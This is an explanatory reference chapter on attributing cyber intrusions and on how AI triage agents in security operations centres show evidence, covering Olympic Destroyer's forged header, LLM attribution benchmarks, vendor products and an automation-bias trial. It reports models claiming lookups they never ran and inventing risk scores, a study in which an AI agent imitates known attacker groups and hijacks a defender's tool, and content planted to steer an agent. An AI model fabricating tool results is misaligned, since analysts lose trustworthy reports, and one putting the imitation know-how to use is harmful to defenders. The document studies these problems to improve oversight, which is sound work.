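Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In his constructed example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken control of her machine. The group's leader recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer, who complained about the Defense Department site. The victim's logs lead to Karen. To find George, investigators need her internet provider's customer records and access to her computer. No log on any of these machines could show whether the dinner led to the attack.

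Security companies mostly attribute intrusions to groups, such as Lazarus, which researchers link to North Korea. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, defines a group as a cluster of activity that analysts track under a common name, and notes that organisations may disagree about which activity belongs in it. Attributing an intrusion to Lazarus therefore roughly means grouping it with others that analysts track under that name.

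Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, publishes minimum standards for attributing intrusions. Its analysts usually need at least two related events, such as two banks receiving the same malicious file, to form an "activity cluster", but they don't need to know who sent the file. To treat clusters as the work of one unnamed group, they normally observe the activity for at least six months and compare details such as commands and tool settings. To name a group, they need high confidence, several reliable sources, and evidence about the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

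| Level | Typical evidence | What an outside reviewer can usually open |
|---|---|---|
| Linked activity | Shared addresses, files, tools or commands | The records of both intrusions, if both victims agree |
| Named group | Custom malware, long-term use of the same infrastructure, consistent habits and targets, language or developers' names left in code | Published reports, but rarely the other victims' logs |
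| State or sponsor | Intercepted communications, informants, political context | Often only a government's statement |

Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* points out that intruders can replace a tool more easily than their whole way of working, and advises analysts to ask how exclusive each clue is to one actor. A public password-stealing tool is weak evidence of who was behind an intrusion because anyone can download it.

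The most decisive evidence that a state was behind an intrusion often comes from outside the victim's network. SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* reports that US authorities combine groups' known behaviour with intelligence from the National Security Agency and the FBI. Lin notes that the US reportedly attributed the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea with the help of sensors placed in advance on systems an adversary might use. Sony's own SOC couldn't have searched those systems.

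Governments may also withhold the evidence. On 7 October 2016, two US agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for hacking the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that their statement provided no evidence for this. Without it, readers could judge the finding only by the agencies' reputation.

### Olympic Destroyer

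In February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware attacked computers used for the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, research teams found features in it that they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* concluded that the code similarities gave many leads but no firm answer, and that the mixture might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers.

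The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a block of data called the Rich header, which lists the tools used and how many parts of the program each one made. The security company Kaspersky reported on its research blog, Securelist, that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one in Lazarus malware. The two programs also deleted files in similar ways.

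The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

This contradiction exposed the false flag, a clue planted to incriminate someone else. The researchers also found a version of the wiper whose header appeared genuine. If the header's timestamp is accurate, the attackers built this version shortly after the attack on the hotels. The researchers suspect that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

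An agent that cited the original header would have pointed correctly to an unaltered record, and that record would have supported the claim that the two headers matched. But it would have been a mistake to conclude from the match that the same people wrote both programs. A clue deserves much less weight if an intruder can easily change it. The attackers could replace the header without affecting how the program ran, but to hide the signs of Visual Studio 2010, they would have had to rebuild the program with different tools.

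Kaspersky's accounts of its first reaction differ. The blog post says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. Kaspersky's *The Olympic false flag* says that researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then rechecked the header when the motive and the findings on site didn't fit. A dated record of each provisional conclusion would have shown which account is accurate, and an agent's software could easily keep one.

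Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018). That seems too pessimistic, since Kaspersky's own researchers exposed the forged header within a month. But exposing it didn't identify the attackers, because the header showed only whom they wanted to blame.

### How often do models name the right group?

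Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, built a system that names the group behind an attack and explains its choice. They collected 2,229 published threat reports and put 2,199 of them in a searchable store. They kept back the other 30, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. AURA handled each test case in these steps:

1. GPT-4o extracted the techniques, malware, tools, addresses and dates from the report.
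2. The system searched the store for passages with a similar meaning.
3. Another model call judged whether those passages were relevant.
4. The model under test named the most likely group and a second candidate, and wrote a justification.

The researchers turned off web search so the system couldn't look up the answer. They tested four models from 2024, and the two strongest scored as follows.

| Model | Right group first | Right group in first two | Right country first | Right country in first two |
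|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 63.3% is 19 out of 30 reports, which is impressive given that the catalogue lists more than 150 groups. But each model had three attempts at each report and scored if any was right. A SOC that gets three different names from an agent can't tell which one to believe. An answer counted as right if it matched the published report, so the test measured agreement with a security company's conclusion, which may be wrong.

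The country scores are higher partly because several groups share a country. In one case, AURA chose APT29 when the report attributed the attack to APT28. Researchers link both groups to Russia, so the country was still correct. AURA had matched the attack to a group already linked to Russia, which doesn't mean it had found evidence of Russian government involvement in that attack.

A relevant fact may prove little about who was behind an intrusion. In that case, AURA cited the intruders' use of valid accounts as a reason to suspect APT29, then listed the same technique as a habit of APT28. In another case, it chose Kimsuky over Lazarus because the attack targeted South Korea, while also stating that Lazarus had a history of attacking South Korea.

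A reader could easily miss this, because the justifications are well written. On average, GPT-4o rated them 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness. It was given only the text of each justification, so it couldn't check the facts against the evidence.

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave 15 models about 900 yes-or-no questions on whether someone had planted a clue to mislead. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.679 out of 1, and the weakest model scored 0.286. If half the clues were planted, answering "yes" every time would score 0.667, almost as high as GPT-5.

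GPT-5 did much better, reaching 89.2% accuracy, when it chose the most plausible group from a list of candidates. A SOC that tested an agent only on that task could easily overestimate how well the agent would handle an intruder who wanted to frame someone else.

Meng and colleagues traced many failures to clues that several groups share. In one case, two groups used the same public attack script and, for a time, the same internet addresses, rented from a provider that tolerates criminal customers. One group had also deliberately copied the other's working rhythm. The system attributed both campaigns to one group, although their malware and targets differed.

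The researchers' main remedy is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the date or the victim's industry, and see whether the answer changes. This raised GPT-5's score on the false-flag questions by 0.088. The test takes little effort, and a SOC could run it on any attribution. However, it deliberately leaves techniques and malware behaviour unchanged, and a careful imitator copies these, so an answer could pass the test and still rest on forged evidence.

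### Can an AI agent imitate a known group?

In *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued that AI agents "fundamentally undermine" attribution based on behaviour. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and patient intruder, often working for a state. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and told it to behave like one of five groups: APT28, APT29, APT41, APT44 or Lazarus. They based the instructions on each group's public page in MITRE ATT&CK.

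Each attacker faced an AI defender that had 30 minutes to prepare. The researchers ran every combination of five groups, two simulated networks and two defender models, making 20 experiments. They counted all ten attacks on the company network as successful, with 2 to 12 machines compromised in each. The other network was divided into well-separated segments, and all ten attacks there ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

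On the company network, most of the techniques the attacker used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. The share ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a capable model could pass for a known group without special skill.

The attackers also behaved alike. All five started with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten company-network experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defender's own tool for managing computers, and used it to control machines, a tactic that no group's profile included.

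Balassone and colleagues use these findings to make two arguments. The first is that an analyst may wrongly blame Lazarus if an agent can convincingly imitate it. The second is that an analyst can't blame anyone in particular if every agent leaves much the same traces. The evidence better supports the second argument, and they write that the traces "bear little resemblance" to the assigned profiles.

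The 55% to 80% figures don't show that an analyst would have confused the agent with the real group. Nobody in the main experiments tried to name the group from the records, and the paper doesn't report how well each attack matched the other four profiles. Many groups use the same common techniques, so an attack in the style of APT28 might match APT29's profile almost as well. The paper presents pass-the-hash (signing in with a stolen password hash instead of the password) as typical of the APT28 attacks, but its list of techniques also shows pass-the-hash in attacks that imitated Lazarus, APT41 and APT44.

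The agents also failed to reproduce much of what analysts rely on to name a group. None used custom malware, encrypted its control traffic, got in through targeted phishing emails or tried to destroy forensic evidence. Unit 42 looks beyond general technique labels even when deciding whether activity is the work of one unnamed group. Newer models may be able to reproduce some of these behaviors, but an imitator would also need to sustain the imitation across several victims for months.

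Other evidence doesn't depend on the intruders' behaviour. An intelligence service may intercept their messages or have an informant among them, and police may find out who paid for a server. The Cipher Brief therefore argues that false flags may be meant to undermine public confidence in an attribution, and so make it harder for a government to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services.

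The argument in *Synthetic APTs* is a more serious problem for an agent in a security operations center (SOC) than for a government. The agent usually works from the company's logs and public profiles of attacker groups, and an imitator can read the same profiles. A match with a published list of techniques should count as only weak evidence of who was responsible, especially now that an intruder can have a model imitate the techniques on the list.

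### How the same clues fit several culprits

Suppose somebody asks the agent in the FIN-22 case who attacked the workstation, and the agent finds a published report on an espionage group, Group A, that sends fake invoices containing encoded scripts. The agent notices several similarities between the report and the case, and names Group A as the attacker.

Intelligence analysts can test such a conclusion with a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They list the plausible culprits, compare every clue with each of them, and look mainly for evidence that counts against a culprit. The table adds three invented clues to the FIN-22 records.

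| Clue | Group A | Criminals using public tools | Somebody imitating Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emailed invoice file launched an encoded script (R2, R3, R4). | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| FIN-22 contacted an outside address every five minutes (R5, R6, R7). | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The script downloaded a public password-stealing tool. | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A published report linked the address to Group A last year. | Fits | Fits if the criminals rented the address later | Fits |
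| A comment in the script is in the language Group A is thought to speak. | Fits | Fits if they speak it or copied the script | Fits |

Even if every clue had a pointer that supports it, the evidence would not be enough to name Group A. The first three clues are equally likely whoever the culprit is, so they don't change the odds. The address and the comment make ordinary criminals somewhat less likely, but they don't help distinguish Group A from an imitator.

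The last column makes imitation look a little too likely, because a good enough imitator could have left almost any evidence. Most intruders probably don't imitate another group, so the analyst should start by treating imitation as unlikely. It becomes more plausible if someone would gain from Group A being blamed, or if a clue is suspiciously easy to find.

A clue is more useful if it is hard to fake. If the script contained an unpublished tool that investigators had seen only in Group A's earlier intrusions, the case against Group A would be much stronger. A contradiction like the one in Olympic Destroyer would weaken the case. An agent should therefore search for records that could rule out its main suspect.

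### What a checkable attribution should state

An attribution should first state its level. For FIN-22, the agent might report that the intrusion is probably connected to one at a supplier in March, because both involved the same unpublished script, and that its methods resemble those publicly reported for Group A. Each claim needs its own pointers to evidence. If the agent writes only "Group A", a reader may take it to mean that a particular government was responsible.

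Each claim also needs its own confidence level. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a US intelligence scale, reserves "high confidence" for sound arguments based on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps in the evidence. The agent could have high confidence in the link to the supplier but low confidence that Group A was involved.

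Unit 42 also rates the reliability of each source from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. It gives telemetry an A by default and lowers the rating if someone may have tampered with the logs. Separate ratings are useful for a record like R4, where the mail log is reliable but the sender chose the file name.

The report should then list the alternatives the agent considered and the record that counts against each one. If no record rules out an imitator, the report should leave that possibility open. *Threat Attribution Framework* (Hilt) describes how the security company TrendAI tests its attributions for bias and keeps a temporary stage between grouping activity and naming a group. A SOC can do something similar by having its agent stop at "unidentified group" unless a person approves a name. A wrong name can lead the attacked company to spend its time defending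 against the wrong intruder's methods.

Some evidence has to stay secret, for example to protect an informant or another victim. The report should still state what kind of evidence it is, who holds it, which claim depends on it and whether anyone independent has examined it. It should also give the strongest conclusion that the open records support on their own. If a government has blamed a state for the attack, the agent can report the accusation, but it shouldn't present it as its own finding, because neither the agent nor its reviewer can examine the evidence.

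## What evidence do deployed products show their users?

A company that buys an AI agent can't easily add receipts or bindings to it, so a reviewer can check only what the vendor chose to store and display. This varies widely between vendors. Dropzone AI lets a reviewer read every query and open the raw response. Microsoft's agent closes some alerts by itself, and Microsoft describes the agent's steps and reasoning but not its queries.

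### Five products compared

The table draws on Dropzone AI's *Investigation Reviews Deep Dive*, Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, and Microsoft's guide to its Security Alert Triage Agent. It also draws on a blog post in which Elastic, a search and security software company, describes the agents in its own SOC. These documents contain only what the vendors say about their products, so a feature marked "not stated" may still exist.

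| Product and date of documentation | Queries the agent ran | Raw records | Export | What the agent didn't search | Closes alerts without human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI (22 November 2026) | Shown in full | Shown | PDF or JSON report | Not stated, apart from a list of alerts it never investigated | Analysts close cases, but customers can automate follow-up |
| Elastic's own SOC (undated, version 9.5.1) | Listed in the agent's report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
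| Microsoft (15 May 2026) | Steps shown, query text not stated | Evidence shown, raw records not stated | Verdict details can be copied to the clipboard | Not stated | Yes, if the agent finds a false alarm |
| Google (12 November 2026) | Steps shown, query text not stated | "Supporting data" shown, format not stated | Not stated | Not stated, apart from suggested further sources | Not stated |
| CrowdStrike (24 November 2026) | Not stated | Answers trace back to data, method not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The customer decides |

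Dropzone AI comes closest to providing a trail that an outsider could check. Its "Evidence Locker" lists each system the agent accessed, the exact query, and the response in raw and processed form. For claim 6 in the FIN-22 report, a reviewer could read the query behind R8 and see whether it covered all 30 days. The agent can also question employees about an alert, and the product keeps the conversation, which preserves local knowledge that might otherwise be left out of the ticket.

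The reviewer still wouldn't learn that the firewall receives no logs from laptops used at home. None of the five vendors describes a list of logs that were missing, expired or outside a search. They also don't describe a hash or signature that would show whether somebody had changed a stored record. Dropzone AI doesn't specify whether its exported report includes the raw responses. If the report omits them, an auditor needs access to the product to see them.

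### Which alerts get a second look?

Microsoft's agent marks an alert as a false positive and resolves it, or leaves the incident open for an analyst. In May 2026, it did this for phishing reports, and support for some cloud and identity alerts was in preview. Microsoft says the agent improved triage accuracy in controlled evaluations. An analyst can open a graph of the agent's decisions, and Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, logs them. But the analyst needs at least the same permissions as the agent to view its results. For phishing reports, those include permission to read the content of employees' email, which a company may not want to give an outside auditor.

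Google's agent first assesses an alert's details and metadata, and if it considers the risk low, it can end the investigation without searching for anything. The trail for such an alert may contain little besides the alert. The agents in ALERT-BENCH did no better than chance when they dismissed alerts without retrieving a record, though Google's agent may be much better at recognising harmless alerts. Google's guide doesn't describe automatic closure. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that the agent supports closing alerts and had investigated more than 5 million of them by June 2026.

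In 2025, Google Cloud promised a "fully transparent audit log" of its security agent's evidence and reasoning. Analysts can now follow an investigation on a timeline. The product guide also describes a separate audit log, which an administrator has to turn on. The guide's examples only find log entries for starting or retrieving an investigation, which could show who opened a case but not why the agent dismissed an alert.

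CrowdStrike writes that "Every answer traces back to the data behind it", but does not explain whether the customer sees a log record or a summary. Its triage agent returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. Customers set the rules for closing or escalating an alert. They can also build their own agents, for which CrowdStrike offers execution traces and audit logs.

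Even with Dropzone AI, a reviewer can close a case without opening the evidence. Dropzone AI's *Investigations* describes a view where an analyst reads a summary of the agent's reasoning and clicks a button to close the case. It recommends this view for getting through many cases quickly. Customers can also set their own code to run when an investigation finishes, according to Dropzone AI's *Response Actions and Automations*.

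Dropzone AI advises customers to review at least 10 to 15 investigations a day for the first few weeks, starting with those marked urgent, malicious or suspicious. That order is sensible for stopping attacks quickly, but it puts benign verdicts last, and nobody else is likely to check those. A SOC should set aside part of its review time for a random sample of benign verdicts.

### How Elastic went from 60% to 92%

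Elastic describes its own deployment in unusual detail, including parts of the prompts. At first, its agents worked mainly from the current alert, and their verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than handling the case themselves.

Elastic raised the figure to 92% without changing the model. It gave the agents more information and divided the work as follows:

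1. Ordinary software retrieves the investigation guide for the detection rule, details about the user from the personnel system, and the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the past 30 days.
2. The first agent, the Pattern Finder, compares the alert with those cases. It can't run searches.
3. The second agent follows the investigation guide, searches the logs and reaches a verdict.
4. The third agent turns the results into a short comment for the case file and for Slack, the team's chat service.

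The personnel details include whether someone joined in the past 90 days or will leave in the next 90. The engineers who wrote the rules also write the investigation guides, so each type of alert has its own instructions. These inputs are good evidence that an agent's usefulness depends heavily on what its operator tells it about the company.

The 92% figure is harder to interpret because a verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason an analyst selected when closing the case. When the figure was 60%, analysts ignored the agents' summaries and presumably reached their own conclusions. By the time it reached 92%, analysts were reading the summary, double-checking it and closing the case. Some of the rise may therefore come from analysts agreeing with a verdict they had just read.

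The agents also learn from the decisions that Elastic later uses to score them. The Pattern Finder's prompt includes an instruction to treat analysts' past closure reasons as the truth. If analysts have been wrongly closing a certain kind of alert, the agent may copy the mistake and be scored as correct. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 false positives would score 96% but misclassify the other two.

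The prompt also requires a link to any earlier case with exactly the same activity. The link helps a reviewer, but it is evidence only that an analyst closed a similar case, not that the current activity is harmless.

Elastic's system keeps some useful evidence. The second agent has to list the queries it ran, and the third is told to format them as links. An analyst who doubts a finding can rerun the query. However, the model writes the list itself, so it may not match the searches that actually ran.

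The summary prompt specifies one or two sentences with "no hedging", written for an analyst who has five seconds. The comment includes a confidence percentage, but a reader in a hurry may miss the reason for any doubt, such as a log the agent couldn't search. After the reported improvement, Elastic added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case. The button can't explain that earlier improvement, but it makes later scores harder to interpret because an analyst can confirm a verdict without opening any records.

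Elastic also states that the Pattern Finder's behaviour "cannot be overridden by injected content" because the agent has no tools. This claim is too strong. The agent still reads details of the current event, and a cover story planted in those details could affect its analysis, which the second agent uses to reach the verdict.

### A test for lookups that never happened

In another post, Elastic describes how it tests models for a more basic failure, in which an agent reports the result of a lookup it never made. The company simulates an intrusion in a working copy of its product and gives every model the same agent, tools, data and 21 tasks. A full round with more than two dozen models produces over 500 conversations.

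In one task, the model has to look up a suspicious file on VirusTotal. The file's hash belongs to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by design, so the correct answer stays the same between runs. In a recorded run, the model called the tool, which showed that 65 products flagged the file and three didn't, and the model reported the 65 detections.

A model could easily have guessed that the file was malicious, because the prompt describes it as the loader for a known piece of malware. To catch such guesses, Elastic's software records each tool call with its inputs and results. The judge, either a person or another model, sees the complete record without the models' names.

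Elastic calls its scoring rule "No tool call, no credit", but a model that skips a required tool call can still earn up to 6 points out of 10 for a plausible answer. Elastic reports that models have called files malicious or harmless without checking, and have invented risk scores when a tool would have provided the real ones. Its post doesn't give the rate of either failure.

The test doesn't measure whether a model can correctly dismiss harmless activity. All 21 tasks concern the same intrusion, which is real within the simulation, so a model that called everything malicious would usually reach the right verdict. The score also combines answer quality with tool choice, so it doesn't measure how many individual claims were supported by a record.

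### Why an accuracy figure says little about evidence pointers

CrowdStrike advertises accuracy of more than 98% for its triage agent. According to a footnote, this is how often the agent's decisions match those of analysts in CrowdStrike's own managed service. Rapid7 (2025), another security company, reported 99.93% for its AI-driven triage.

Accuracy figures like Rapid7's mean little when attacks are rare. If only successful attacks needed escalating, an agent that dismissed every alert at the supercomputing centre would have been about 99.99% accurate, which is higher than Rapid7's figure. Buyers therefore need to know how many attacks the agent dismissed as well as its overall accuracy.

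Accuracy also measures only whether the verdict is correct, so the FIN-22 report would count as a success in any of these figures despite its bad pointers.

In Elastic's case files, an analyst who accepts a verdict as correct can still note that the summary explaining it was wrong. But the note is optional, and the 92% figure doesn't account for it. None of the five vendors' documents gives the share of pointers that lead to a record or the share that support their claim.

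Some vendors explain individual decisions. Rapid7 lets customers see which inputs influenced its model when the model helped close an alert as benign, such as an alert about certutil, a Windows tool that both administrators and intruders use. This is more useful than the verdict alone, but an input can influence the model without being evidence that the activity was harmless.

### Do security teams trust these agents?

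In a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of teams using AI required a person to review each verdict before closing the alert (Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). Prophet Security, an AI SOC platform vendor, commissioned the survey (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*), and the research firm ViB conducted it. Prophet Security's director of product marketing published the results in August. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* repeats the 57% figure but attributes the survey only to "an AI SOC platform vendor".

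The 57% represents about 57 teams from a fairly small group of 100, because only 40% of respondents had AI running in their SOC. The 96% that Expert Insights describes as "near-universal" AI adoption includes organisations that were only evaluating or piloting AI.

At 40% of teams, senior analysts checked a sample of the AI's verdicts, while 19% of teams relied on the vendor's accuracy figures and 5% had no formal process for checking (teams could name more than one method). Only 30% said the AI agreed with an experienced analyst at least 90% of the time, and 22% put agreement between 50% and 69%. These are the teams' own estimates for many different products, but they are well below the figures that vendors advertise.

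The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published two easily confused surveys in 2026. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a sponsored report, covers 536 security and IT practitioners. Use of AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. More people were using the tools, possibly for harder work, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean the tools got worse.

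Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports that two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Bromiley told the site that practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert was a real attack.

The other survey is SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 responses and whose sponsors include the threat-intelligence company Dataminr (Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 2026). It found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's tool without customising it (Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*). Those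 SOCs depend especially heavily on the evidence the vendor chose to show.

In November, the press article *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported that 39% of respondents to a Dropzone AI survey used AI in full production and that 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. Dropzone AI sells agents that investigate alerts, as does Prophet Security, whose own survey put the average share of uninvestigated alerts at 28%. Both companies benefit from a high number, and the gap between their figures is a good reason not to rely on either.

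Adoption figures also depend on what counts as AI. According to Vectra AI, the research firm Gartner estimated in June 2026 that AI SOC agents had reached 1% to 5% of their potential market. A SOC whose analysts occasionally ask a chatbot to explain a script could reasonably say it uses AI without having an agent that investigates alerts.

In Prophet Security's survey, 41% of respondents named a lack of explainability or transparent reasoning as a barrier, second only to data privacy at 44%. More explanation alone may not remove that barrier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published survey figures in which 89% of security professionals said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, but 74% were still limiting the AI's freedom to act until explainability improved.

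## Do analysts check the evidence they are given?

In Prophet Security's survey, more than half of the teams using AI had a person review every verdict, but review helps only if the reviewer would notice a wrong verdict.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system didn't flag. The best experiment so far suggests that security analysts are especially likely to miss attacks that an agent has labeled harmless.

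### Microsoft's trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's agent for phishing reports on 167 security analysts from outside the company. Bono works at Microsoft, and the paper doesn't name the model behind the agent. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

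- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, but without verdicts or rationales, and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

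Every analyst could also open a folder for each email, with a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and any attachments.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. Bono made each false "not malicious" verdict by attaching the rationale for a harmless email to a similar malicious one. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one false "not malicious" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts misclassified each kind of email.

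| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors with the agent (aware group) | Errors without it (control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (false) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts missed 46% of malicious emails when they saw a false "not malicious" verdict, compared with 17% in the control group. Each queue held only one such email, so about 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference.

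The verdict may not explain the whole gap, because the aware group also saw these emails later in a sorted queue. The blind group could have helped separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report how often that group missed these emails.

The analysts also saw very little evidence in the sense used in this reference. One sample rationale for a harmless email includes the phrase "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware" and mentions the sender's domain, the branding and the unsubscribe options, but it has no pointers to the files in the folder. Bono made sure that no detail in a false rationale obviously conflicted with the email. The trial therefore measured how analysts respond to a verdict with a plausible explanation, and can't show how they would respond to a verdict with checkable pointers.

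### Should analysts skip the benign verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails that the agent calls malicious, which is how Microsoft's product already works. Bono argues that reviewing the emails it calls benign takes time and adds little protection, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Under this policy, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

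Much of that gain depends on how accurate the agent is. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on this collection, but only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, and an agent that missed a fifth of all malicious emails would still have an 8.6% chance of catching all 11. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, the agent caught close to 80% of malicious emails. At that rate, and if 20% of emails are malicious, the productivity gain falls to 3.1 times.

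The policy also means that nobody catches the attacks the agent misses, whereas the analysts who saw the false verdicts still caught 54% of such attacks. The next table applies the trial's error rates to 100 malicious emails, of which the agent flags 80.

| Who reviews what | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails with a benign verdict that analysts wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review everything without an agent | 82 | 35% |
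| Analysts review only the malicious verdicts | 70 | None |
| Analysts review everything and see every verdict | 81 | 14% |
| Analysts see the malicious verdicts but review the rest without a verdict | 87 | 35% |

These are estimates, and the last row is the least certain. Analysts who knew they were reviewing the emails the agent had left would expect few attacks and might look less closely than the control group did. Bono reports no statistically significant loss of detection under the policy when the agent catches 80% of malicious emails. But the paper's average detection rates are 70% with the agent and 79% without it, and a trial this size could easily miss a real difference.

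The false verdicts mainly made analysts more reluctant to call an email malicious, and only slightly worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. Among emails with a benign verdict, the control group flagged 83% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones, while the aware group flagged 54% and 14%. The control group's d′, a standard measure of how well people distinguish two categories, was about 1.3, and the aware group's was about 1.2.

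The trial's rules encouraged this. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Under the cost formula for escalation, they should therefore call an email malicious only when the chance that it is malicious is at least 1 in 5. Bono had told the aware group that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so an analyst who saw nothing suspicious would score best by agreeing. Speed also counted towards pay. A SOC that considers a missed attack hundreds of times worse than a false alarm should want its analysts to behave quite differently.

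Reviewing every benign verdict would still take a lot of analyst time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails in a week, about 12% of them malicious, and the agent catches 80% of those. If a fifth of its malicious verdicts are false alarms, it labels about 880 emails benign, 24 of which are malicious. Analysts in the aware group spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they match its total only if they are minutes.) At that speed, analysts would need about 26 hours to review all 880 and would catch 13 of the 24 malicious emails.

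Few SOCs would spend two hours per phishing email caught, so Bono has a point about the time review takes. But the trial doesn't justify dropping review entirely. A SOC could review a random sample with the agent's verdict hidden, which would show how often the agent misses attacks. It could also require better evidence before the agent dismisses anything, as Tsegai and colleagues did with AIDA, so that reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch.

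### What analysts kept in a working SOC

The university study by Banstola and colleagues followed analysts doing their normal work, with real alerts and an agent they could ignore. From late April to the end of July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets. The researchers compared each of the agent's drafts with the report the analyst eventually filed.

Analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). In the 34 tickets where they didn't keep the recommendation, they replaced it with no action, often while keeping nearly everything else. They were willing to overrule the agent, but the study can't show how often they were right because nobody independently investigated the tickets.

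When the analysts disagreed with the agent, they lowered its verdict in 34 tickets and raised it in two. The published counts also imply that they closed as benign all 38 alerts the agent had called benign. Those verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts at a university are harmless. But the study contains no case in which an analyst caught a wrong dismissal, so it provides little evidence about the mistake that mattered most in Microsoft's trial.

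There are some signs that analysts check the evidence. They added at least one image of their own to 51 reports, and filled in missing details about a device, user or network message in 12. But they sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 tickets and asked for raw evidence just six times. They could also read the tool results on screen, which the counts don't include, so the study can't show how many records they looked at.

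These were also some of the SOC's more experienced analysts. Managers chose who got access partly to reduce the risk of missed errors, and newer staff might have accepted more of what they were given.

### Screenshots

At first, the agent reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so Banstola and colleagues changed the software to take a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The model could write only text, so it couldn't have produced the screenshots.

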